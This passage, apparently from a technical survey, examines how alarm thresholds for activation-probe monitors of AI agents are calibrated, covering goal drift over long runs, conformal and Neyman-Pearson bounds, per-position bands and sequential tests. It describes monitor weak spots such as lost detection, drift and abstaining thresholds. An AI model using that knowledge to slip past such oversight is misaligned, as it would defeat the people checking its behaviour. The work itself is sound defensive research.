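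The 38% share comes from *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), which analyses a real voice agent for older adults, with labels for assistant turns that drifted. In sessions on physical wellness, drift rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the conversation to a peak of 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. It stayed at or below 11% in a second session type and 6% in a third. Unlabelled late turns from the wellness sessions would therefore be a poor benign reference for a probe meant to detect this kind of drift.

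Evidence on agents is more mixed. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, they told the models to minimize emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then to maximize profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much of the budget remained in stocks that didn't fit the current goal. Most models drifted more after the 32-step phase than after the 16-step one.

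The difference also appeared when GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, carried out the first phase and ten further steps before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached zero drift within ten steps after the 16-step phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after the 32-step phase.

This partly supports the objection. The models often put new money into profitable stocks and failed to sell old holdings. A longer first phase leaves more holdings to sell, so the higher scores may not come from context length itself. In a simpler test, with 30 steps of pressure against a single goal, every newer model showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues also measured behaviour, not activations, so we can't tell from their results how much a probe's average score would rise.

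*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off over many turns and that reminders of the goal lowered it. A plateau would keep the loss from growing with length but wouldn't reverse it. If the share settles at 20%, full standardization still cuts detection to 11% in the example.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that subtracting an average over examples can remove signal as well as background. To study what a model computes internally while it outputs filler tokens, the researchers decoded likely words from its intermediate layers, subtracted each word's average probability at the same layer and position, and had a second model work out the hidden steps from the rest. Subtraction raised accuracy from 73.8% to 82.4% when the filler was dots, but in the worst case lowered it from 90.6% to 79.1% when the filler was counting, because the digits being counted were often part of the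 hidden calculation.

### Which runs to estimate from

**Verified benign runs.** If reviewers remove every run with the target behaviour, π is zero and the objection no longer applies. The remaining runs still contain the ordinary content of late positions, such as tool output and error messages. Verification is labor-intensive because someone has to read each long run to its end, and the table shows that missing 1% of cases lowers detection by about five points. Reviewers should not select runs by the probe's own score, because discarding the highest-scoring 5% of benign scores lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, and the resulting threshold gives 2.3% false alarms instead of 1%.

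**Neutral padding.** The statistics can also come from short benign excerpts placed after neutral text, as in the control test for probes. No agent is pursuing a goal in this text, so the statistics contain no goal drift to subtract. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) uses a stricter version, which repeats the same segment along the sequence and compares the activations at the end of each copy. Because the content is identical, the researchers attribute any difference to position, although later copies may also attend to earlier ones, depending on the attention mask.

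Padding requires few resources, but it doesn't correct benign drift caused by content. If the average score rises by 0.5, with 0.2 due to position and 0.3 due to content late in the sequence, padding corrects only the 0.2. If the standard deviation is unchanged, the false-alarm rate then falls from 3.4% to 2.1% instead of to 1%.

**Runs of a fixed task.** Runs are easier to verify when they repeat a task whose steps a program can check. Some kinds of task also seem to cause less drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a linear projection of activations that reflects how far a model stays in its usual assistant role. Across long conversations with three models, the projection was generally stable for coding but often declined in philosophy and therapy conversations. Standardizing with statistics from coding runs would therefore leave that decline detectable. But it could cause false alarms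 in benign therapy conversations if those differ from coding in other ways. And a fixed task isn't necessarily benign, as the investment simulation shows.

Vashurin and colleagues take another approach, removing the whole trend in uncertainty with length and then adding back the part that reflects real changes in quality. In translation, output quality barely changed with length, so they subtracted the full trend. In mathematics, longer answers were more often wrong, so part of the rise in uncertainty was justified. They estimated that part from labelled answers and restored it. Doing the same for a probe requires labelled long runs, and a developer who has those can simply estimate the standardization statistics from the benign ones.

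Verified benign runs are the best basis for the final correction, since only they include normal late content without the target behaviour. Padding is more useful as a diagnostic. If the average score rises with position in ordinary runs but stays flat with padding, either the content or the behaviour has changed, and someone should read the late parts of those runs before subtracting anything.

### Hard tasks, agent steps and positions without data

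Even a fully benign reference set can be misleading, because not every run reaches a late position. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids with obstacles. Each run could last at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, so only grids with a shortest path of at least 14 steps can contribute data at step 20. The model also chose fewer optimal actions on larger and more obstructed grids, so late steps in such a dataset come disproportionately from tasks it handles badly.

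Changes in the mix of tasks can create apparent drift even when no run has changed. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with benign scores averaging 0, and end early. The other half are hard, with scores averaging 0.5 throughout. Once the easy tasks finish, the overall mean rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and standardization raises the late threshold by 0.25. If the starting threshold is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1, an easy task that runs long then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 1%. Comparing early and late activations only within runs that reach the late band removes this effect, because the same tasks contribute to both averages.

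Developers also have to choose whether to measure position in tokens or in agent steps. One tool reply may add 50 tokens and another 20,000, so an agent's tenth step could come at token 3,000 or token 200,000. Attention sums over tokens, so the token index is the natural choice for changes caused by the architecture. Goal drift and the stage of a task probably follow the number of steps more closely. A table indexed by tokens alone mixes early and late stages of work. Indexing by both separates them, but twenty token bands and six step bands make 120 cells, many of them nearly empty.

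There are no statistics for positions beyond the longest reference run. Reusing the last band's values there assumes that the drift has stopped. If the table ends at 65,536 tokens but the average benign score keeps rising by 0.1 standard deviations with each doubling in length, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 2.5% by 900,000 tokens, almost four doublings later. Extending the trend would work in this example, but not if the statistics change abruptly, as they did when Dong and colleagues ran models past their trained windows.

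The architecture sometimes justifies reusing the last values for later positions. When every layer attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, information from the start of the sequence can travel only that far per layer. Dong and colleagues found that tokens beyond the total distance it can travel by a given layer share the same positional mean. With a window of 80 tokens, the limit at layer 7 is 560 tokens, so later positions need no separate means. A model with even a few full-attention layers before the probe has no such limit. Its operator should treat scores beyond the last band as uncalibrated until longer benign runs are available.

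## How is an alarm threshold recalibrated on held-out long runs?

A developer who has complete benign runs can use them to set a new threshold without changing the scores. The new threshold accounts for any change in the mean, spread or tails of benign scores that appears in those runs, and for how false alarms accumulate over many checks. Its reliability depends on the number of independent runs, which is usually small when runs are long.

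### One maximum per run

When the threshold τ is constant, a run's highest score determines whether it triggers an alarm, so τ can be set using only the highest scores from a sample of benign runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to monitor agents whose runs vary in length. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the probe, including its layer, its aggregation rule and the prompt format.
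2. Collect n independent benign runs that played no part in training the probe and that resemble the runs expected in deployment, including in length.
3. Score each run to its end and keep only its maximum.
4. Sort the n maxima from highest to lowest.
5. Choose a rank r, set τ to the r-th highest maximum, and raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above τ.

For a rolling-window probe, the maximum is the highest window score. If a probe gives one score per run, such as a mean, that score replaces the maximum. The monitor must not stop any calibration run, because a stopped run might have scored higher later.

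The calibration runs must also be separate from any data used to develop the scoring method. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failing agent runs, includes a finite-state monitor whose risk estimates and threshold come from the same runs. The paper therefore treats that threshold as an empirical setting without a formal guarantee.

### Why tokens are not separate samples

A hundred runs of 10,000 tokens contain a million scores, but setting the threshold at a quantile of those scores would fix the false-alarm rate per check, not per run. Scores from the same run are also correlated, so the million scores carry far less information than a million independent ones.

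If 5% of benign runs contain a long error log on which every token scores high, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of including no such log. In that case, scoring more tokens from the same 20 runs won't reveal one.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) illustrates the same problem using students sampled from several classrooms. Students in the same classroom may resemble each other more than students in different ones, so the pooled students may not be exchangeable. Whole runs can be related in the same way, for example when they share a task template. In a test on a browser agent, Gao therefore counted each template as one calibration unit, however many runs it produced.

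### Controlling the rate on average

Suppose the n calibration runs and one new benign run are exchangeable, and no two maxima are equal. The new maximum is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the r-th highest calibration maximum exactly when it takes one of the top r places, so

P(false alarm on the new run) = r / (n + 1)

Split conformal calibration picks the largest r for which r/(n + 1) is at most the budget α, where n is the number of held-out runs. A 5% budget requires at least 19 runs, since 1/(19 + 1) = 5%, and a 1% budget requires at least 99.

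This argument holds however the scores within a run are related. A more cautious method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the budget equally among the T steps of a run and calibrates each step separately. At a 5% budget, it needs 359 calibration runs for 18 steps and would need 19,999 for 1,000 steps, while calibrating on whole-run maxima needs 19. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the two methods on an 18-step image generator, where an alarm predicts that the output will copy a training image. For two kinds of score, the false-alarm rates were 2.1% and 1.7% with the Bonferroni correction, and 4.4% and 5.0% with whole-run maxima. Both methods detected over 99% of copies, but whole-run maxima raised alarms earlier on average.

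Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extends the guarantee to other costs. Let L_i(τ) be the cost of run i at threshold τ, for example the number of alarms it triggers, capped at B. The cost must never increase as τ rises. The method picks the lowest τ for which

(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on the new run. If we knew that loss, we could pick the lowest threshold τ′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs is at most α. The actual loss is at most B, so τ′ is at most the chosen τ, and the new run's loss at τ is no greater than at τ′. Since τ′ doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 runs, exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be the new one. The new run's expected loss at τ′ therefore equals the average over all n + 1 runs, which is at most α.

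If the loss is 1 for a run with an alarm and 0 otherwise, then B = 1 and the rule reduces to split conformal calibration. With few runs, a large cap prevents the method from guaranteeing a low average. For example, with 100 runs and a cap of 20 alarms per run, the B term alone is about 0.2 alarms per run, so the method can't guarantee an average below that.

A threshold can meet its error target on average and still do much worse on some kinds of runs than on others. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which still meets a 10% error target. Similarly, if 10% of benign runs are very long, a threshold can meet a 10% false-alarm target even if every one of those long runs triggers an alarm. One response is to vary the threshold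 with run length.

### Controlling the rate for one calibration set

The conformal guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a developer has only one. An unlucky sample of low-scoring runs gives a threshold that is too low, and the false-alarm rate stays too high as long as that threshold is in use.

To bound the chance of this, let t be the score that a share α of all benign runs exceed. The chosen threshold gives a false-alarm rate above α exactly when it lies below t, which happens when at most r − 1 of the n calibration maxima exceed t. Each maximum exceeds t with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

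P(true rate > α) = Σ_{j=0}^{r−1} C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^{n−j}

The developer chooses the largest r that keeps this probability at or below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses this bound for Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps one kind of error and then minimizes the other.

The lowest possible risk comes from r = 1, where the threshold is the highest calibration maximum. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, so the method needs

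n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A 5% rate at 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs, which give a probability of 0.95^59 = 0.0485. With 58 runs the probability is 0.0510, just above the 0.05 limit. At the same confidence, a 10% rate requires at least 29 runs and a 1% rate at least 299. With fewer runs, the algorithm of Sadhuka and colleagues returns an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

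Both guarantees concern the distribution of the true false-alarm rate over repeated calibration sets. When the threshold is the r-th highest maximum, this distribution is Beta(r, n − r + 1). Split conformal calibration controls its mean, r/(n + 1), and the Neyman-Pearson bound controls its upper tail. Both methods take the threshold from the same sorted list of maxima and differ only in the rank they use.

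Exchangeability is enough for the guarantee on the average, but the tail bound needs the stronger assumption that runs are independent and come from one distribution, as Gao points out. Tied scores don't break either guarantee if the system raises an alarm only for scores above τ, because ties can then only lower the false-alarm rate.

### A worked case with 100 benign runs

The table applies both methods to 100 benign runs, with 95% confidence for the Beta bound.

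| Budget | Method | Maximum used as threshold | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Split conformal | 10th highest | 9.9% | 45% |
| 10% | Beta bound | 5th highest | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 5% | Split conformal | 5th highest | 5.0% | 44% |
| 5% | Beta bound | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 1% | Split conformal | Highest | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1% | Beta bound | None | – | – |

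The fifth-highest maximum is a 5% threshold under one guarantee and a 10% threshold under the other. At that threshold, the true rate varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and the developer can be 95% confident only that it is below 8.9%.

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which detects fewer harmful runs. Suppose the maxima of benign runs follow a standard normal distribution, and those of harmful runs follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Raising the threshold to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% then lowers the detection rate from about 91% to 83%.

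Labelling errors matter most among the highest-scoring runs. If a reviewer wrongly discards the top two benign runs, the run originally ranked fourth moves up to second, and the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% rises from 3.7% to 26%. A harmful run left in by mistake raises the threshold, so the probe detects fewer harmful runs.

Thresholds chosen without a confidence margin often give more false alarms than intended. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that gave at most 5% false alarms. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%.

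Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, found a similar pattern with a probe that predicts a robot's failures from its model's activations. They tried several false-alarm targets on 14 splits of their data. On new attempts at familiar tasks, conformal thresholds on run maxima met the target in 57% to 71% of the splits. A method with 90% confidence, which also had to guarantee early detection, met the target whenever it returned a threshold, but it returned none in four to seven of the 14 splits. The test sets were small, so chance probably accounts for some of the conformal method's misses.

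### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied the Beta bound at 95% confidence to activation monitors in four settings. The first monitor detects high-stakes conversations, on McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, and the second predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The third predicts whether an agent will obey injected instructions, on the AgentDojo benchmark, and the fourth predicts whether an agent will fail a browser task, on ST-WebAgentBench.

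| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Injected instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Browser-task failures | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

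Gao had required at least 80% detection at both budgets, but no monitor reached that level. Adding text-based features to the activations raised detection of high-stakes conversations to 64% and 74%, but barely changed the results for refusals.

Detection was low for different reasons in different settings. With 69 calibration units, the threshold must be the highest calibration score to meet the bound at a 5% false-alarm budget. The expected false-alarm rate is then 1/70, or 1.4%, so most of the budget goes unused. The refusal monitor had 372 units, so its threshold could be as low as the 12th-highest score. Even without the confidence margin, it detected only 75% of refusals at the 5% budget, so more calibration data would not have raised detection to 80%.

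The browser agent has 23 task templates, but a 10% budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59. The thresholds are therefore infinite, and the monitor abstains. Gao does not count its zero false alarms as a success, because a monitor that can't raise an alarm would have no false alarms on any test set.

In the AgentDojo test, a calibration unit is one case that the agent attempted ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt triggers the monitor, so the 18.7% is not a per-run rate. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counts toward both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. This unit suits a system that retries its tasks, and Gao warns against applying the result to a system that runs each task once. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case, the monitor that combines activations with text features raised false alarms on 4 of 34 cases at the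 10% budget. Cutting the number of attempts also left fewer cases for calibration, and only four of the ten single-attempt versions had enough for a 5% threshold.

The 18.7% corresponds to 14 false alarms in 75 cases, at a threshold whose false-alarm rate had a certified upper bound of 8.9%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the error rate on a finite test set follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for chance in both the calibration and test sets. With the threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, this distribution gives an average of 3.7 false alarms in 75 cases and a 0.17% probability of 14 or more. The calibration and test cases therefore almost certainly differed, although the model, code and threshold were the same. Correcting for such a mismatch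 requires other methods.

The false-alarm rate also varied between groups of tasks. At the 5% budget, a text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

### Conformal and ordinary thresholds at a 1% target

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal calibration with three ordinary ways of setting a threshold on phishing and spam email classifiers. The simplest takes a quantile of the raw validation scores. Temperature scaling first rescales the scores with a single fitted number, and isotonic regression converts them to probabilities with a fitted step function. The target was a 1% false-alarm rate. The conformal thresholds were set using 2,000 legitimate emails, and the test set contained another 3,911.

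| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw quantile | False alarms, conformal | Detection, raw quantile | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw quantile for all three classifiers. Isotonic regression also gave the same results for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised BERT's false-alarm rate to 1.3%. Claude and GPT-4o returned only 11 and 10 different scores, respectively, so many emails shared each one. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores and can't separate emails that have the same score.

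Conformal calibration can't separate emails that have the same score, so only a few thresholds were available. For GPT-4o, the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within the 1% budget on the calibration emails had a false alarm rate of 0.1% on the test set and caught 56% of the unwanted emails. Averaging three randomized answers per email produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73% of the unwanted emails, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

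The large gap for Claude probably comes more from tied scores than from the conformal correction. With 2,000 examples, the correction moves a 1% threshold by only about one rank. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so sampling error would be about a quarter of a percentage point, far less than the three-point overshoot. The ordinary methods seem to have placed the threshold at a score that many legitimate emails shared. For BERT, whose scores were much finer-grained, conformal calibration made little difference.

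Linear probe scores are usually fine-grained as well, but rounding can create ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every sigmoid output above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Many long runs could then have a maximum score of exactly 1, and a threshold of 1 would never raise an alarm. Calibrating on the linear score before the sigmoid, stored at higher precision, avoids this.

Emails are also much easier to collect than long agent runs. When Bista and colleagues reduced the calibration set to 100 emails, BERT's false-alarm rate still averaged 0.6%. But the standard deviation across samples was 0.6 points, so some samples gave rates above the 1% target.

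### Lost separation and the cost in detection

In the running example, a late threshold of 3.30 restores both the false-alarm rate and detection, but only because harmful scores shift in the same way as benign ones. Suppose instead that late benign scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2, while harmful scores keep their mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1. The same threshold still restores the false-alarm rate, but detection falls to 38%. AUROC drops from 0.983 to 0.945.

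Detection can also fall when runs get longer and nothing else changes. In the earlier example with independent token scores, a 1% per-run false-alarm rate required a threshold of 3.72 at 100 tokens and 5.59 at 900,000. A single harmful token whose score averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, exceeds the lower threshold 90% of the time and the higher one 28% of the time.

Recalibrating a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so how well an alarm detects errors also depends on the score it uses. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated constant thresholds to flag wrong solutions to mathematics problems while the model was still writing. At a target of 30% false alarms, scores from a separate verifier model detected over 90% of wrong solutions, while the writing model's own token probabilities detected about half.

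A developer who cares more about misses than false alarms can calibrate on harmful runs instead. Schirmer and colleagues swap the roles of the two classes in this way, which bounds the miss rate but leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. Podolinsky and colleagues require limits on both rates and return no threshold if they can't certify one that meets both limits.

Limits on both rates also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. If a share π of runs is harmful, at least a share β of those trigger an alarm, and at most a share α of benign runs do, Bayes' rule gives

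P(harmful, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 75% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones, about 1.5% of its alarms are real, or one in 68. If detection falls to 38% and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, about one alarm in 132 is real.

A developer has to change the probe to recover lost detection. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor to rank well specifically at false-alarm rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A separate attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

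## Should the threshold change with position or run length?

A single threshold calibrated on each run's maximum score can meet the overall false-alarm budget and still produce most of its false alarms on long runs, or miss most harmful text early in a run. A threshold that moves with the benign scores corrects for drift, and separate budgets for different stretches of a run limit false alarms on long runs. In published experiments, neither a band nor a separate model for each step consistently beats a constant threshold.

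### How a constant threshold distributes errors

Suppose every run has 20 independent checks. As in the running example, benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the first ten checks, then mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 in the last ten. A constant threshold of 3.59 gives a per-run false-alarm rate of 5%, but 97% of the false alarms come from the late checks. Harmful scores average 3 early and 4.1 late, so the probe flags 28% of harmful checks early and 66% late. With a threshold of 2.80 for early checks and 3.86 for late ones, the per-run false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the probe flags 58% of harmful checks in both halves.

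Even without drift, a constant threshold produces false alarms in a larger share of long runs than short ones. Suppose all benign scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, but 90% of benign runs have 20 checks and 10% have 500. A threshold of 3.14 gives a false alarm in 5% of runs overall, but in 1.7% of short runs and 35% of long ones. The long runs therefore account for 70% of the false alarms.

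### Separate thresholds by run length

One response is to sort the benign calibration runs into length groups and rank the maxima within each group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal calibration. It bounds the per-run false-alarm rate within each group, provided the calibration and deployed runs in that group are exchangeable.

In the example with two run lengths, a 5% false-alarm rate for each requires a threshold of 2.80 for short runs and 3.71 for long ones. If a harmful check's score averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of catching it falls from 81% to 61% in a long run and rises by about eight percentage points in a short one. When scores don't drift and harm is equally likely at every check, a constant threshold catches the most harmful checks for a given expected number of false alerts. Setting separate thresholds by run length therefore gives up some detection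 to make false-alarm rates more even. That may be worthwhile if each alarm stops the agent, since a 35% false-alarm rate would make long tasks hard to finish.

Nobody knows a run's final length while it is still going. Choosing the threshold by the length so far doesn't solve this, because every long run is first treated as a short one. By its 20th check, it has already had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the thresholds for longer runs then allow another 5%.

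| Rule | Threshold, checks 1–20 | Threshold, checks 21–500 | False alarms, short runs | False alarms, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.7% | 35% |
| By final length | 2.80 or 3.71 | 3.71 | 5% | 5% |
| By length so far | 2.80 | 3.71 | 5% | 9.6% |
| Budget split in half | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.5% | 4.9% |

Grouping by final length works if the monitor only selects completed runs for review. During a run, a developer can group by something known at the start, such as the type of task or the step limit. The developer can also use the highest threshold of any group the run could still end up in. Here that threshold is 3.71 throughout, which reduces the false-alarm rate on short runs to 0.2%.

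Splitting the false-alarm budget requires only the current position. The developer divides positions into bands, gives each band a share of the budget, and calibrates each band's threshold on the highest score within the band from every run that reaches it. On average over calibration sets, at most a fraction α_g of the benign runs that reach band g raise an alarm there, where α_g is the band's share. The per-run false-alarm rate over all runs is at most the sum of the shares, however the scores depend on each other. This doesn't strictly bound the rate for long runs as a group, because they may already score higher than other runs in the early bands.

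The shares need not be equal. A developer can give more of the budget to positions where harm is more likely, or halve the share with each new band so that the total never exceeds 5%, however long the run gets. But halving soon becomes impractical, because the sixth band's share is 0.08% and a finite threshold there requires at least 1,279 benign runs that reach that band.

### A threshold that follows the benign scores

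A time-varying band adjusts the threshold to the typical benign score at each position. *The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) presents a conformal method for this that treats a whole curve as one observation. Applying it to a probe takes four steps.

1. Estimate the mean m_t and spread q_t of benign scores at each position from one set of runs.
2. For each run in a separate calibration set, compute the maximum over t of (s_t − m_t)/q_t.
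3. Rank these maxima and choose a cutoff k, just as for raw scores.
4. Raise an alarm when s_t > m_t + k q_t.

The band is therefore a single threshold, k, on the maximum of standardized scores. Standardization determines how the raw-score threshold varies along the run, and ranking the maxima sets the false-alarm rate. Bad estimates of m_t and q_t can reduce detection, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because calibration and deployed runs are transformed the same way. In the drift example, k is 2.80, which gives the thresholds of 2.80 and 3.86.

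The band guarantees the per-run false-alarm rate only on average over the usual mix of run lengths, so the rate can differ between long and short runs. In the example with two run lengths, m_t is 0 and q_t is 1 everywhere, so the band is a flat line at 3.14 and long runs still have a 35% false-alarm rate.

Robotics researchers use such bands widely to detect when a robot is failing at its task, but some versions lose the exact guarantee:

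- *Foresight* (2026) estimates the mean curve from the same runs that it ranks. Each run pulls the mean toward itself, so its deviation is too small. With 20 runs, a new run's deviation at any one step has a standard deviation about 5% larger.
- *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile without the conformal correction and describes its false-alarm level as approximate. For a 5% budget and 20 runs, the ordinary quantile is the second-highest maximum, which gives an average rate of 9.5%.
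- *ReAP* (2026) estimates the mean and spread from about 30% of its successful runs and sets the width with the other 70%. Its final step also uses an ordinary quantile, without a finite-sample guarantee.
- *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a simpler alternative that adds a fixed number of standard deviations, taken from a normal distribution, to the mean. At best, this controls the per-check rate, so false alarms still accumulate over a run.

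Researchers disagree about whether bands suit runs of varying length. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because some of its tasks vary greatly in length. Yet *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proves that the false-alarm bound for its conformal band holds for runs of any length up to the longest calibrated one. The problem seems to be practical. If one run finishes a task in 50 steps and another takes 400, they are at different stages of the task at step 40, and only a few runs last long enough to provide estimates for late steps. *ReAP* includes a version that indexes the mean and spread by task stage, which should help with the mismatch in stages.

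### The SAFE detector

*SAFE* (2025) is close to an activation probe with a band. It reads the final-layer activations of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, and predicts whether the robot will fail. It uses the one-sided band from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and calibrates it on successful runs.

One version of the detector sums its outputs over time, so even a successful run's score keeps rising. A constant threshold on that sum would partly act as a limit on run length. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues more generally that fixed thresholds ignore how failure scores naturally change over time.

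The band is meant to limit the chance that a successful run ever triggers an alarm. *SAFE* calibrated it on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, where exchangeability may not hold. The false alarm rate was close to the target on two benchmarks and above it on three. Evidently, a band that follows the average score on familiar tasks can be wrong for other tasks.

### Density models for each step

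Sadhuka and colleagues model how scores behave at each step of a run, then combine the evidence in a sequential test. Their method, e-valuator, tracks the ratio

M_t = p_harmful(s_1, …, s_t) / p_benign(s_1, …, s_t)

which is large when the score history looks more like a harmful run than a benign one. In their experiments, "harmful" means that the agent will give a wrong answer.

If both densities are exact, M_t averages 1 over benign runs at every step. Suppose the monitor stops a run as soon as M_t reaches 1/α. The average at stopping is still at most 1, and each stopped run has a value of at least 1/α, so at most a fraction α of benign runs can ever reach that threshold. Ville's inequality therefore bounds the per-run false-positive rate without calibration runs. If run length is unrelated to the scores, the bound holds for long runs as well as short ones.

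In practice, the densities are unknown. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier at each step to estimate the ratio, which requires labelled examples of both classes. Past the longest length for which they have examples of both, they reuse the last classifier. Because Ville's bound can fail when the ratio is estimated, they take the maximum of M_t on each of a separate set of benign runs, rank these maxima, and use the ranking to set the threshold. With a chosen confidence, this bounds the per-run false-alarm rate over the usual mix of run lengths, even if the ratio estimates are poor.

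The comparison of the options used HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a 40% false-alarm budget. A language model estimated the agent's chance of success after each step.

| Score and threshold | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score, ranked maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Density ratio, variant of Ville's bound | 41% | 84% |
| Density ratio, ranked maxima | 31% | 78% |

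Modelling each step may explain only part of the gap between 36% and 78%. The constant threshold on raw scores used less than a third of its budget, probably because many runs tied at the same maximum. The density ratio breaks such ties because it uses the full score history. A linear probe with finely graded scores would have fewer ties to break, so it might gain less.

### Constant thresholds against sequential tests

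Schirmer and colleagues compared two constant thresholds with two versions of e-valuator. One constant threshold controls the false-alarm rate on average, and the other controls it with high confidence. One version of e-valuator uses Ville's bound and the other uses ranked maxima.

They tested the monitors on three datasets:

- **MATH.** Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems, getting 90% and 26% right. A separate model scored each step.
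- **Anthropic's red-teaming data.** People tried to get harmful answers from a language model over several turns. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn.
- **FineHarm.** A small language model, trained on this dataset to detect harm token by token, scored single responses.

Three of the four monitors kept false alarms within budget, but the version with Ville's bound exceeded its 5% and 10% budgets on Mistral's solutions. That version also detected the most errors at small budgets, partly because it raised too many alarms.

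On MATH, e-valuator with ranked maxima performed about as well as the high-confidence constant threshold. E-valuator detected the most harm in the red-teaming data, while the constant thresholds did best on FineHarm. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the thresholding method. Detection came close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming data.

The constant thresholds also raised alarms earlier. On MATH, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while e-valuator flagged them much later. These averages include only detected errors, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH with an older scoring model. At a 30% budget, e-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

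Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a constant threshold doesn't account for any systematic change in the score with the step, and they suggest calibrating a threshold for each step in future work. Ignoring this change did little harm on their datasets, but they don't report how much the benign scores drifted.

### Three calibration rules on unfamiliar robot tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues applied three calibration rules to their robot-failure probe, VLA-TuG. The first sets a constant conformal threshold on run maxima, and the second uses the same kind of band as *SAFE*. The third, their own joint rule, has one target for false alarms and another for detecting failures before they happen. It tests 181 constant thresholds, computing an exact binomial p-value for each target at each threshold and keeping the larger one. Among the thresholds that pass with 90% overall confidence, it picks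 the one that detects the most failures early.

The false-alarm target held in the following shares of the 14 data splits on tasks absent from training and calibration. The joint rule's share covers only splits where it returned a threshold.

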